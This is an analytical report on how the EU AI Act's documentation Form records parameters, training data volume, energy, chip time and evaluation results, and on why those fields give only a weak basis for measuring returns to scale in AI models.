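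| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Over 1 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Over 1 trillion |

If the active share falls from one model to the next, total parameters exaggerate the growth in compute. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. With total parameters, the formula gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 5.3 times the V3 figure. With active parameters, it gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the V3 figure. This second estimate is just short of the threshold, before counting any compute used after pretraining. An observer who used the totals would expect the gains from a fivefold increase in compute but see those from a threefold increase, and might conclude that scaling had stopped delivering the expected improvements.

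However, a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models needs the total parameter count as well as the active count. For DeepSeek-V3, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.81 with the total count and 1.88 with the active count. The gap is slightly larger than the gain from the second hundredfold increase in compute in the earlier example. Neither prediction is reliable, because the formula describes dense models. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in factual knowledge, while active parameters explained 41 per cent.

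### Estimating active parameters from inference compute

In the inference-compute field, a provider might report the computation needed to generate 100,000 tokens. At two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-V3 would need

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 100,000 = 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP.

The AI Office could reverse the calculation by dividing 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP by 200,000, which gives 37 billion active parameters. Because the recorded total is 671 billion, the Office could then tell that the model is sparse. A dense model of the same total size would need 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP for the task.

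National authorities could do the same, since they also receive the inference figure. They would then know a closed model's active parameter count more precisely than its total count.

Dividing training compute by six times the number of training tokens gives another estimate of active parameters, also about 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3. But if the compute figure is off by the 30 per cent that the Commission allows, the estimate could be anywhere from 26 to 48 billion, and compute spent on synthetic data would distort it further. Comparing the training and inference estimates is more useful as a check on the provider's calculations. If training compute gives 671 billion active parameters and inference compute gives 37 billion, the provider has probably used the total parameter count in the training formula.

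Even an exact count of active parameters depends on whether it includes the input embeddings, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion active parameters without the input embeddings and 3.75 billion with them for the same 31.7-billion-parameter model. Looking up an entry in the table takes almost no arithmetic, so an estimate from inference compute should come out near the lower count. A published figure could be 13 per cent higher than that estimate without either being wrong.

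### Limits of the estimate

The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, whose cost for each new token grows with the length of the text. From the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it comes to about 5 million operations for every earlier token, so at about 15,000 tokens it equals the cost of using the 37 billion parameters. A provider can therefore generate 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3 and get very different results:

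| How the model generates 100,000 tokens | Inference compute | Implied active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 texts of 1,000 tokens | 7.6 × 10^15 FLOP | 38 billion |
| 10 texts of 10,000 tokens | 9.9 × 10^15 FLOP | 49 billion |
| 1 text of 100,000 tokens | 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP | 160 billion |

These figures assume very short prompts. The AI Office could subtract the compute used for attention if it knew the length of the texts and the dimensions of the attention layers. But the Form recommends only about 100 words for the model's design specifications, and a provider could easily leave those dimensions out.

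Newer models make the correction harder because their developers have redesigned attention to reduce the compute it needs. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as its predecessor V3.2, although it has more active parameters. (DeepSeek weights operations by numerical precision in this comparison.) Anyone who inferred active parameters from a benchmark at that context length would wrongly conclude that V3.2 has more.

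The Commission's guidelines offer little help in deciding when attention's share of compute is negligible. Under a footnote in the annex, attention can be ignored for a dense model if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. A model with a billion parameters would easily meet this condition even with a million tokens. The Commission seems to have misstated the rule, because the 2020 paper it cites for the formula, by Kaplan and colleagues, compares the context with the width of the model's layers, not the parameter count. That test is far stricter, since DeepSeek-V3's width, for example, is only 7,168.

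Providers can also freely choose the task. If one reports the compute for solving 50 mathematics problems without giving the number of tokens, nobody can work out the compute per token. A long prompt also adds computation, so a provider that counts only the generated tokens will make its model look larger. The Form's sample entry of 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP and its sample task of 100,000 generated tokens don't match, because together they would imply more than 2.5 trillion active parameters.

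Oliver and Bommasani interpret the energy consumption listed in Annex XI as covering both training and inference. Inference energy depends on more than the model, so a footnote to the inference compute field limits it to the computation, which depends only on the model. The field is therefore a stand-in for energy, and that purpose did not require standardising the task in a way that would reveal active parameters.

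The footnote also suggests that the figure shouldn't change with the hardware. Yet the Form calls for the name of the hardware used to "measure or estimate" the computation. The hardware matters if a provider estimates the computation from chip time. The Commission's 30 per cent margin applies only to training compute, and the Form's only accuracy requirement for inference compute is that it be given to two significant figures.

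*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for the field to be removed, arguing that the Act covers only the compute used to develop a model. The final Form kept the field, and the footnote bases it on the Act's energy requirement, which the submission's objection doesn't address.

The AI Office may not need this indirect route, because the Code also requires signatories to supply additional information that the Office needs for its tasks. The Office could therefore ask a provider directly for the number of active parameters. It would have to justify the request, but the answer would not depend on the provider's choice of benchmark.

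## Data volume

Predicting a model's loss with a scaling law requires the number of tokens the model trains on. The European Union's Annex XI requires only "the number of data points", and the Form lets the provider choose the unit. The Form's figures for testing and validation data hardly matter for returns to scale, because developers use that data to check a model, not to train it. The training figure matters a great deal, but a provider could report very different numbers in good faith.

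### Collected, distinct and processed data

A developer first collects data, for example by crawling websites, licensing archives or generating text with another model. It then removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. The remaining data, with each item counted once, is the distinct data. During training the model may go through some of this data several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. The number of tokens processed is the number of distinct tokens multiplied by the number of passes.

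The word "size" in the Form suggests the amount of distinct data, but the field does not rule out the amount processed, or even all the data the developer collected for training.

The number of distinct tokens and the number of tokens processed can differ greatly. "Model G" in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens processed. Its provider could put either 6.1 × 10^10 or 1.0 × 10^13 on the Form. The annex uses the processed count to estimate training compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With the distinct count, the same formula would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, too low by a factor of about 164.

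The choice also changes the loss that a scaling law predicts. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the term for limited data is 0.39 with 61 billion tokens and 0.09 with 10 trillion. The difference of 0.30 is larger than the combined gain from all three 100-fold increases in compute in the earlier example.

Neither prediction is right, because a model learns less from text it has already seen. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much less in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes added less and less. Their formula converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

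D_eff = U × [1 + r × (1 − e^(−R/r))],

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and r is a constant that they estimated at about 15.4. For Model G, R is 163 and the exponential term almost vanishes, so D_eff is about 16.4 × 61 billion, or 1.0 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the 164 passes were worth a tenth of what the processed count suggests, though so much repetition strains any fitted formula. Anyone testing a scaling law therefore needs both the distinct count and the number of passes.

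The Form has no field for the number of passes over the training data. A provider might mention it when describing the training process, since the European Commission's sample text for that field includes "a single epoch", but the sample is only an illustration.

The AI Office could sometimes work out the number of passes itself. Dividing Model G's training compute by six times its parameters gives 9.6 trillion tokens processed. If the provider had recorded 6.1 × 10^10 data points, the Office could infer about 158 passes, close to the true figure. This method works well for extreme repetition, but it can't distinguish one pass from 1.3, given the 30 per cent margin on compute. Private synthetic data would also inflate the result, because the compute used to generate it can count towards the training compute.

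An average would also hide a lot. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually complete breakdown for a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters:

| Source | Distinct tokens | Passes | Share of tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 | 15% |
| Web text rewritten by a model | 290 billion | 5.2 | 15% |
| Other synthetic text | 290 billion | 13.8 | 40% |
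| Code, partly synthetic | 820 billion | 2.4 | 20% |
| Academic papers, books, forums and similar | 580 billion | 1.7 | 10% |

The training data contains about 3.3 trillion distinct tokens, and Microsoft trained the model on about 10 trillion, so it used each token about three times on average. But it used most of the web text only once and the synthetic text nearly 14 times.

Even a developer that keeps careful accounts has several totals to choose from. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the raw tokens and planned passes for every source used to train Soofi S, a publicly funded German model, as well as the sources considered but left out. In the first phase, the team had a pool of 23.05 trillion tokens, calculated by multiplying raw tokens by planned passes, and used 20 trillion of them. In the second phase, they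 had a pool of 6.3 trillion and trained on about 6.6 trillion, so they repeated some of the data. Over the whole run, the pools total 29.5 trillion tokens, and the model processed 26.7 trillion. The AI Office would see 3.0 × 10^13 or 2.7 × 10^13, depending on which total the developer reported. National authorities could see 3 × 10^13 either way, because they get only one significant figure.

### What counts as a data point

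A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, and different developers' tokenizers split the same text differently. For example, a tokenizer that averages four characters per token turns 40 trillion characters of text into 10 trillion tokens, while one that averages five produces 8 trillion. If a provider switches from the first to the second between two models, its recorded data volume falls by 20 per cent even though it used the same text.

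The Form asks providers to define the unit, but a provider that writes "tokens" has arguably done so. Droste and colleagues treat their source counts for the first two phases as approximate because they took them from the descriptions that accompany published datasets. The model's own tokens are the right unit for estimating compute, because processing each one takes a roughly fixed amount of compute. Characters or bytes would be better for comparing how much text two providers have used.

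**Text and video.** The Form suggests hours or frames as possible units for video, but a provider may also convert everything into tokens. An hour of speech contains about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. If a developer trains only on transcripts, a million hours of video adds about 12 billion tokens. If it instead samples one frame per second and represents each frame with 256 tokens, the same video adds about 920 billion, and doubling the sampling rate doubles that figure. A total in tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share is text, and readers can't work out from hours alone how much data the model processed.

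This problem already affects published figures. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company used more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts, captions or metadata. Those hours could amount to billions or trillions of tokens.

**Private synthetic data.** The Form has a tick box for non-public synthetic data that the provider created or commissioned. A provider that generated 1 per cent of its training data ticks the same box as one that generated 90 per cent. The provider also has to describe the models and methods it used to generate the data, but it doesn't have to state the amount.

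A rule requiring providers to report the percentage of synthetic data would also need to specify whether it means distinct tokens or tokens processed. In Phi-4's training data, rewritten web text and other synthetic text make up 18 per cent of the distinct tokens but 55 per cent of the tokens processed, before counting any synthetic code. A provider could also use a model to turn one article into ten versions and count them as ten times as much distinct text, even though they contain few facts that weren't in the original.

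In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts at tasks, so "training data" could mean either the tasks or the attempts. Suppose a developer has a million problems of 200 tokens each, and the model makes 64 attempts at each problem, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. The problems total 200 million tokens and the attempts total 640 billion, 3,200 times as many.

The Form takes its definitions of data categories from the template for a separate public summary. That template defines synthetic data as the outputs of "another AI model" and puts data that people generate for reinforcement learning under other sources. A model's attempts at its own training tasks fit neither description well, so the definitions don't settle how to treat them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the prompts and preference data used in reinforcement learning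 as part of the training corpus but doesn't mention the model's attempts.

This gap makes the field less useful as developers do more reinforcement learning. A provider that counted only prompts could greatly increase its training and still report almost the same data volume.

### The figure that providers must publish

Data volume is the only scaling quantity in the Form that providers must also make public, and they need only give a rough range. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, to publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template gives three ranges for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A provider may instead give an approximate size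 in another unit.

The upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times the lower limit. The top band has no upper limit, so a provider could double its data from 15 to 30 trillion tokens without changing its answer. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the data term falls from 1.24 to 0.09 across the middle band. In the top band, it could be anywhere between 0 and 0.09, a range about as large as the combined gain from the second and third hundredfold increases in compute.

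The template's size figure is measured after pre-processing and before training, which suggests that it covers distinct data. On that reading, Model G belongs in the middle band, while the amount it processed in training would put it at the edge of the top band. Providers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", a term the template doesn't define. It could cover a constantly updated news feed, and perhaps the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

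Published summaries show how little providers have to reveal. Microsoft (2025) put Phi-4 in the middle band, which includes the model's 3.3 trillion distinct tokens but would also include 2 billion. The band does not reflect repetition, and the entry for synthetic data says only "Yes". The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Apertus 1.5 models, is more informative because the institute volunteered a figure and named its tokenizer.

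| Model | Date of summary | Text band | Figure volunteered | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | November 2025 | 1 billion–10 trillion | None | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 | July 2026 | Over 10 trillion | 17 trillion | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Over 10 trillion | None | Yes, with types of generating model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Over 10 trillion | None | Yes, with some generating models named |

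DeepSeek's V4 models would fall in the same band as Apertus, although DeepSeek trained them on nearly twice as much text. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro. OpenAI's summary covers GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so OpenAI may not publish a new figure even if it trains a later version on more data.

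The bands don't separate the rest of the market much better. When the blogger Maynard compared 11 summaries in July 2026, six providers had chosen the top band and five the middle one. None had chosen the lowest, which is unsurprising because a model with a billion parameters trained once on a billion tokens would use only 6 × 10^18 FLOP, far below the 10^23 that the Commission treats as an indication of a general-purpose model.

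The European Commission calls the ranges "very broad". It chose them to protect trade secrets, and it designed the summary mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books needs the list of sources far more than the number of tokens. But the summary's stated aims also include supporting scientific research, and the ranges do little for that. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting approximate ranges instead of precise figures on the size and composition of datasets.

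AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models for which its researchers believe a summary is mandatory but could not find one. According to the tracker, the AI Office is investigating compliance. The Office can fine a provider that fails to publish an adequate summary up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stricter enforcement would produce more summaries but not more precise figures, because a provider that correctly ticks "more than 10 trillion" has met the size requirement.

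### Whether training text is running out

The data field is most relevant to the claim that developers are running out of text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the supply of high-quality public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. If developers had to stop adding data while their models kept growing, returns to compute would fall, as in the earlier example with data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens.

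From the figures on the Form, the AI Office could see whether a provider's data volume was still growing, but not why. If a provider records 1.5 × 10^13 tokens for one model and 3.0 × 10^13 for the next, it may have found another 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of human writing, in which case the shortage hasn't arrived. It may instead have trained on the same text twice or generated the second half with a model, and either could be a response to a shortage.

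A flat figure would be just as ambiguous, since a developer may prefer less data of higher quality. Microsoft repeated data in Phi-4 for reasons other than scarcity. In one experiment, its researchers trained pairs of models on equal numbers of tokens. One model in each pair made 4 passes over the synthetic data and the other made 12, with fresh web text making up the rest. The models with 12 passes did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, despite seeing less new text.

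Another of their experiments suggests that human text is harder to replace for tasks that require factual knowledge. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data, with more than 20 passes over each source. It matched or beat an earlier Microsoft model on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Replacing half of the synthetic data with rewritten web pages narrowed the gap to 7.7 points. These results date from 2024 and come from fairly small models, and newer methods of generating data may do better.

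The field therefore leaves part of the claim untested, namely that developers have already used most of the good human text and are making up the difference with repetition and synthetic data. To test this, the AI Office would need the number of distinct tokens, the number of passes and the synthetic share for each source. Phi-4's breakdown gives most of this information in five rows, so the record doesn't need to be long.

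Those counts would still cover only the text a provider had used. Epoch AI's estimate concerns public text, and developers have other sources. Anthropic's summary mentions physical texts it acquired, and OpenAI's mentions material it commissioned from experienced professionals. To judge how close a provider is to running out of text, the AI Office would also need to know how much usable text the provider has collected or could obtain but hasn't yet trained on. Neither the Form nor the public template covers this.

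## Energy, training time and hardware-days

In the Form's remaining fields on training, the provider reports energy use to at least two significant figures and training time to at least one. It gives the time in both wall-clock days and hardware-days (the number of chips multiplied by days). The European Commission lets the provider define the period measured.

In a study of scale, energy, training time and hardware-days are mainly useful for checking the compute figure, because nobody can perform 10^25 operations without occupying many chips and using a lot of electricity. They don't measure how capable a model is, and they don't appear in scaling laws. Annex XIII of the Act, which sets the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, similarly accepts estimated energy, cost and training time as indicators of training compute. *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a commentary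 by the law firm White & Case, concludes that providers have an extra incentive to use less energy. That incentive is probably weak, since a provider that saves electricity without reducing compute is still subject to the compute threshold.

### Why energy is a poor measure of scale

Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Nvidia's A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at a rated power of 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per joule. Its successor, the H100, can perform up to 989 trillion per second at 700 watts, or 1.41 trillion per joule. A developer that switches from A100s to H100s and keeps the same utilisation therefore gets 1.8 times as much compute from each megawatt-hour. If its next model used the same energy and performed better, a chart of capability against energy would show better performance at the same scale, even though compute had risen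 by 80 per cent.

Hardware-days have the same problem, since an H100-day can supply about 3.2 times as many operations as an A100-day. The Form deals with this by listing the days for each type of chip separately. Wall-clock time is even less informative, because it depends on how many chips the developer used at once and how often training stopped. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training, although the chips spent more than 90 per cent of that time on useful training.

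### A cross-check on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model to show how a check on compute would work. The model dates from 2024, before the documentation duties applied, so the figures come from Meta's publications. According to the paper, it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, so

C ≈ 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

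which matches the training budget in the paper.

Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives the chip time for the 405B model as 30.84 million hours on H100s. That is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. On average, each chip therefore performed

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (1.11 × 10^11) ≈ 3.42 × 10^14 operations per second,

or about 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14. This is the hardware formula from the Commission's guidelines, solved for utilisation instead of compute.

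Meta's paper reports a higher utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. Part of the gap comes from attention, which the simple compute formula omits. An NVIDIA benchmarking guide gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one training sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9 per cent more than the simple formula. Using that count raises the estimated utilisation to about 38 per cent. The chip hours may also include restarts and other time when the chips were not training at full speed.

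The compute figure and the chip hours are therefore consistent, but this is a loose test. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent, so with Meta's chip hours, any compute figure between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP would pass. The AI Office would notice if a provider had doubled or halved the true figure, or had made the 18-fold error that comes from using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, but not if the figure were wrong by 30 per cent.

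The test is even looser if the AI Office doesn't know the numerical precision. An H100's peak throughput is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit, so the upper end of the plausible range would double to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The Form has no field for precision, though a provider might mention it when describing the training process.

Rounding also weakens the check. The table shows what Meta would have recorded at the minimum precision the Form allows for the AI Office.

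| Quantity | Published or calculated | Minimum precision on the Form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 4.1 × 10^11 | +1% |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 1.6 × 10^13 | +3% |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | None |
| H100-days | 1.285 million | 1 × 10^6 | −22% |
| Energy of the chips at rated power | 21,588 MWh | 2.2 × 10^4 MWh | +2% |

The rounded parameters and tokens still give 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the published figure. But the chip-days fall by 22 per cent, and the implied utilisation rises from 35 to 44 per cent. Since 44 per cent is also plausible, the AI Office would have no reason to suspect an error.

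Rounding loses a lot of precision here because the figure begins with a 1. An entry of 1 × 10^6 could represent anything from 950,000 to 1.5 million chip-days, whereas an entry of 9 × 10^6 is accurate to within about 6 per cent. A provider may record more digits and almost certainly has them in its chip logs.

Dividing chip-days by wall-clock time gives an estimate of the number of chips. According to the paper, Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, which would take 78 days to accumulate 1.285 million chip-days. If the two entries were rounded to 1 × 10^6 chip-days and 8 × 10^1 days, the AI Office would calculate 12,500 chips, about a quarter too few. That estimate might help it judge the size of a company's computing cluster, but would not measure how much the training improved the model.

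### Metered and estimated energy

The energy figure for Llama 3.1 405B in the table comes from multiplying the chip hours by the chips' rated power:

30.84 × 10^6 hours × 700 watts ≈ 21,600 MWh.

An energy figure calculated by multiplying chip time by rated power can't confirm that the chip time is right. It could still help the AI Office estimate chip time more precisely, because the Form requires more digits for energy than for hardware-days. Dividing the rounded 2.2 × 10^4 MWh by the energy one H100 uses in a day at its rated power gives 1.31 million chip-days, within 2 per cent of the true number. This works only if the provider explains that it calculated energy this way.

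Annex XI also lets a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption base the figure on computational resources. If the provider calculates the energy figure from its estimate of training compute, the figure can't be used to check that estimate. For example, if Meta had overlooked half of its operations and recorded 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, an energy estimate based on that number and the same assumed efficiency would also be half as large, at about 10,800 MWh, so comparing the two figures would not reveal the error.

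Metered energy use would reveal the error. If the chips ran at their rated power, they would still have used about 21,600 MWh, and the AI Office would calculate a utilisation of 17 per cent, which is low enough to justify asking the provider what it left out. This check would be most useful for models recorded just below 10^25 FLOP, because their providers have a reason to prefer a low count.

Even metered figures are hard to compare unless providers count the same uses of electricity. The processors, memory and fans in a chip's server also use electricity, and the data centre uses more to cool the servers and distribute power. Nvidia's own server for eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, compared with 5.6 for the chips alone. Meta used a different server design, so the following figures for the same chip hours are only a guide. They assume that cooling and power distribution add 10 per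 cent, which is typical of efficient large data centres.

| What the energy figure includes | Energy |
|---|---|
| Chips at rated power | 21,600 MWh |
| Whole servers at maximum power | 39,300 MWh |
| Whole servers at maximum power, with cooling and distribution | 43,300 MWh |
| Whole servers at three-quarters of maximum power, with cooling and distribution | 32,400 MWh |

The last row, which is 50 per cent higher than the chip-only estimate, is probably the most realistic, because servers seldom draw their maximum for long. Separate storage and network equipment would add more. The field covers the "amount of energy used for training", which could reasonably be measured at any of these boundaries, so recording 21,600 or 43,300 MWh to two significant figures suggests too much precision. The provider has to describe its method, but the Form's recommended length for this is only 100 words.

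It is unclear whether Meta's figures cover only the chips or also cooling and other overhead. The model card describes its power figure as the chip's peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", which normally means including that overhead, but the figure is 700 watts, the rating of the chip alone. The card also reports 8,930 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions for the 405B model, or about 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour if only the chips' energy is counted. Without knowing the emissions of the electricity supply, an outsider can't work out how much overhead Meta included. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, a question posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mrchrisadams asked Meta to explain its method and quoted its earlier Llama 2 paper, which used the chips' rated power and acknowledged that actual consumption varies.

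National authorities have more reason than the AI Office to use the energy figure, because they don't receive hardware-days and see compute only as an order of magnitude. If an authority knew that 2.2 × 10^4 MWh represented H100s running at rated power, it could calculate that they ran for about 31 million chip hours. At 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, that would give between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This threefold range is narrower than the tenfold range implied by an order of magnitude, but still too wide to test a scaling law.

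Cross-checks are better at catching gross errors. The Form's sample entries include 4 × 10^5 A100-days, 2 × 10^5 H100-days, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 1.0 × 10^2 MWh. If these described a single model, its chips at rated power would have used 7,200 MWh, 72 times the sample energy figure, and would have needed an implausible 86 per cent utilisation to reach the sample compute figure. The samples only illustrate the format, but a provider that submitted such a combination should expect questions about it.

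### The "N/A" exception

A provider that enters "N/A" for training energy because a supplier withheld critical information should disclose what type of information it lacks. This exception mainly concerns developers that rent chips from a cloud company, which controls the meters and may not reveal how much electricity each customer's servers used.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the AI Act through the legislative process, wrote to the Commission soon after the Code was published, calling the exception a last-minute loophole that defied the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Green Software Foundation, which promotes software with lower emissions, also warns that the exception may undermine the disclosure rules.

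Lagodinsky has a strong argument from the text. Annex XI requires "known or estimated" energy consumption and lets a provider that doesn't know the figure estimate it from computational resources. It has no exception for missing information from a supplier. A provider that can record its hardware-days by chip type can usually look up each chip's rated power and multiply the two.

The same reasoning suggests that providers should rarely be able to enter "N/A" for energy. The Form allows that entry when a provider can't estimate the figure, which is a stricter condition than being unable to measure it. A developer using H100s could hardly meet that condition, but one renting chips might if the supplier keeps their power rating secret. An "N/A" entry also doesn't settle whether the provider has complied with the Act. Outsiders can't tell how often providers enter "N/A", because the completed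 Forms are confidential.

An "N/A" in the energy field matters to research on returns to scale mainly when it replaces metered data, which would provide an independent check on the compute figure. An energy figure estimated from compute would add little. The exception removes any pressure on a cloud company to hand over metered data, because its customer can enter "N/A" instead.

In October 2025, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the exception violated the Act's binding text and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He had wanted the Commission to amend the Code and to approve it by an implementing act so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. The Commission had told him that it could only judge whether the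 Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). She asked the Commission to address the complaint about energy reporting and explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act, an option the Digital Omnibus removed in July.

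The European Ombudswoman closed the inquiry in October. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome, which does not bind the Commission. The Commission could still address the problem without rewriting the Code, because the Form's measurement instructions apply only while there is no delegated act under Article 53(5).

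### Inference energy and the search for a method

Critics also object that the Form omits the energy a model uses during inference, when people run it after training. Annex XI refers to the "energy consumption of the model" and does not limit this to training. The Form covers inference only through a computation benchmark. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) calls for mandatory disclosure for each model, including its energy use during inference and where its computing takes place, and proposes amendments to the AI Act.

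Leaving out inference could exclude most of the energy a widely used model consumes. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. Inference energy could overtake training energy sooner, since chips often achieve lower utilisation when they generate text.

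Measurement has been the Commission's main difficulty. Irina Orssich, its head of sector for AI policy, said at a 2024 event that the negotiators had discussed energy but "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024). She added that the Commission was looking for benchmarks. Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) describes another response to the critics, that energy rules belong in separate laws. The EU has such rules for data centres, including the rating scheme in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). But those ratings can't replace a figure for each model, because they cover whole sites, which can run hundreds of models, and a single model runs at many sites.

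The case for reporting inference energy is mostly environmental. A model's total inference energy depends heavily on how many people use it, so a popular small model could consume more than a much larger one with few users. Energy per task would be more informative about the model, but it would still depend on the chips and software used to run the model.

The Commission is now trying to develop a common method. From April to 15 May 2026, it held a consultation for a study on measuring AI energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers both training and inference. According to the trade publication Enlit, the survey asked whether companies can obtain the data they need, which bears directly on the "N/A" exception. It also asked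 which measures of AI performance would be suitable. Performance matters here because energy efficiency has to be measured relative to useful output, and a token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model.

The study may also lead to an energy label for AI models, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for one. The Commission has the power to set a binding measurement method, but the internal note from February 2026 listed energy reporting among the work to set aside.

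Technical standards are another possible route. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says on its *Energy and resource efficiency* page that the standards the Commission requested on energy and resource use have not arrived, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined. White & Case notes that the Commission's first progress report on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models isn't due until August 2028.

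## The missing outcome: loss and capability scores

A return is an output divided by an input. Parameters, data, compute, energy and chip time are all inputs, so the AI Office also needs a measure of output to work out returns to scale. The obvious candidates are the loss and a capability score, but the Form has no field for either.

The documentation duties come close to covering loss or capability scores in three places. The European Commission's sample description of a training process mentions "the cross-entropy loss", but only as the quantity the developer trains the model to reduce, and gives no value for it. The "benchmarked" inference figure is an amount of computation, not a test result. Providers also record the size of their testing and validation data, but not the model's results on it. Developers track validation loss throughout training, so they almost certainly have that figure.

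The Act requires slightly more than the Form. Article 53(1)(a) includes evaluation results in every provider's technical documentation, but the minimum list in Section 1 of Annex XI does not mention them. The provider of an ordinary model could therefore complete the Form without recording any results. The AI Office could insist on the wording of Article 53, but the provider would still choose which results to give.

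### Evaluation results for systemic-risk models

Section 2 of Annex XI also requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for finding the model's limitations. Providers may use public tests or their own. The annex does not require different providers to use the same test, or a single provider to use the same test from year to year.

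The Code's Safety and Security Chapter requires signatories to include their evaluation results in a model report, which they normally send to the AI Office before releasing a systemic-risk model. For every such model, they must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Their evaluation methods include question sets, simulated tasks, and trials that test whether the model makes people better at something dangerous.

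Providers run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so the results are a poor measure of general capability. Suppose a provider gives three successive models the same 20 hacking tasks, and they solve none, one and 18. The jump may only mean that most of the tasks are about equally hard and the newest model is just good enough to solve them, not that scale produced a sudden gain in capability. If the next model solves all 20, the provider has to write harder tasks, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

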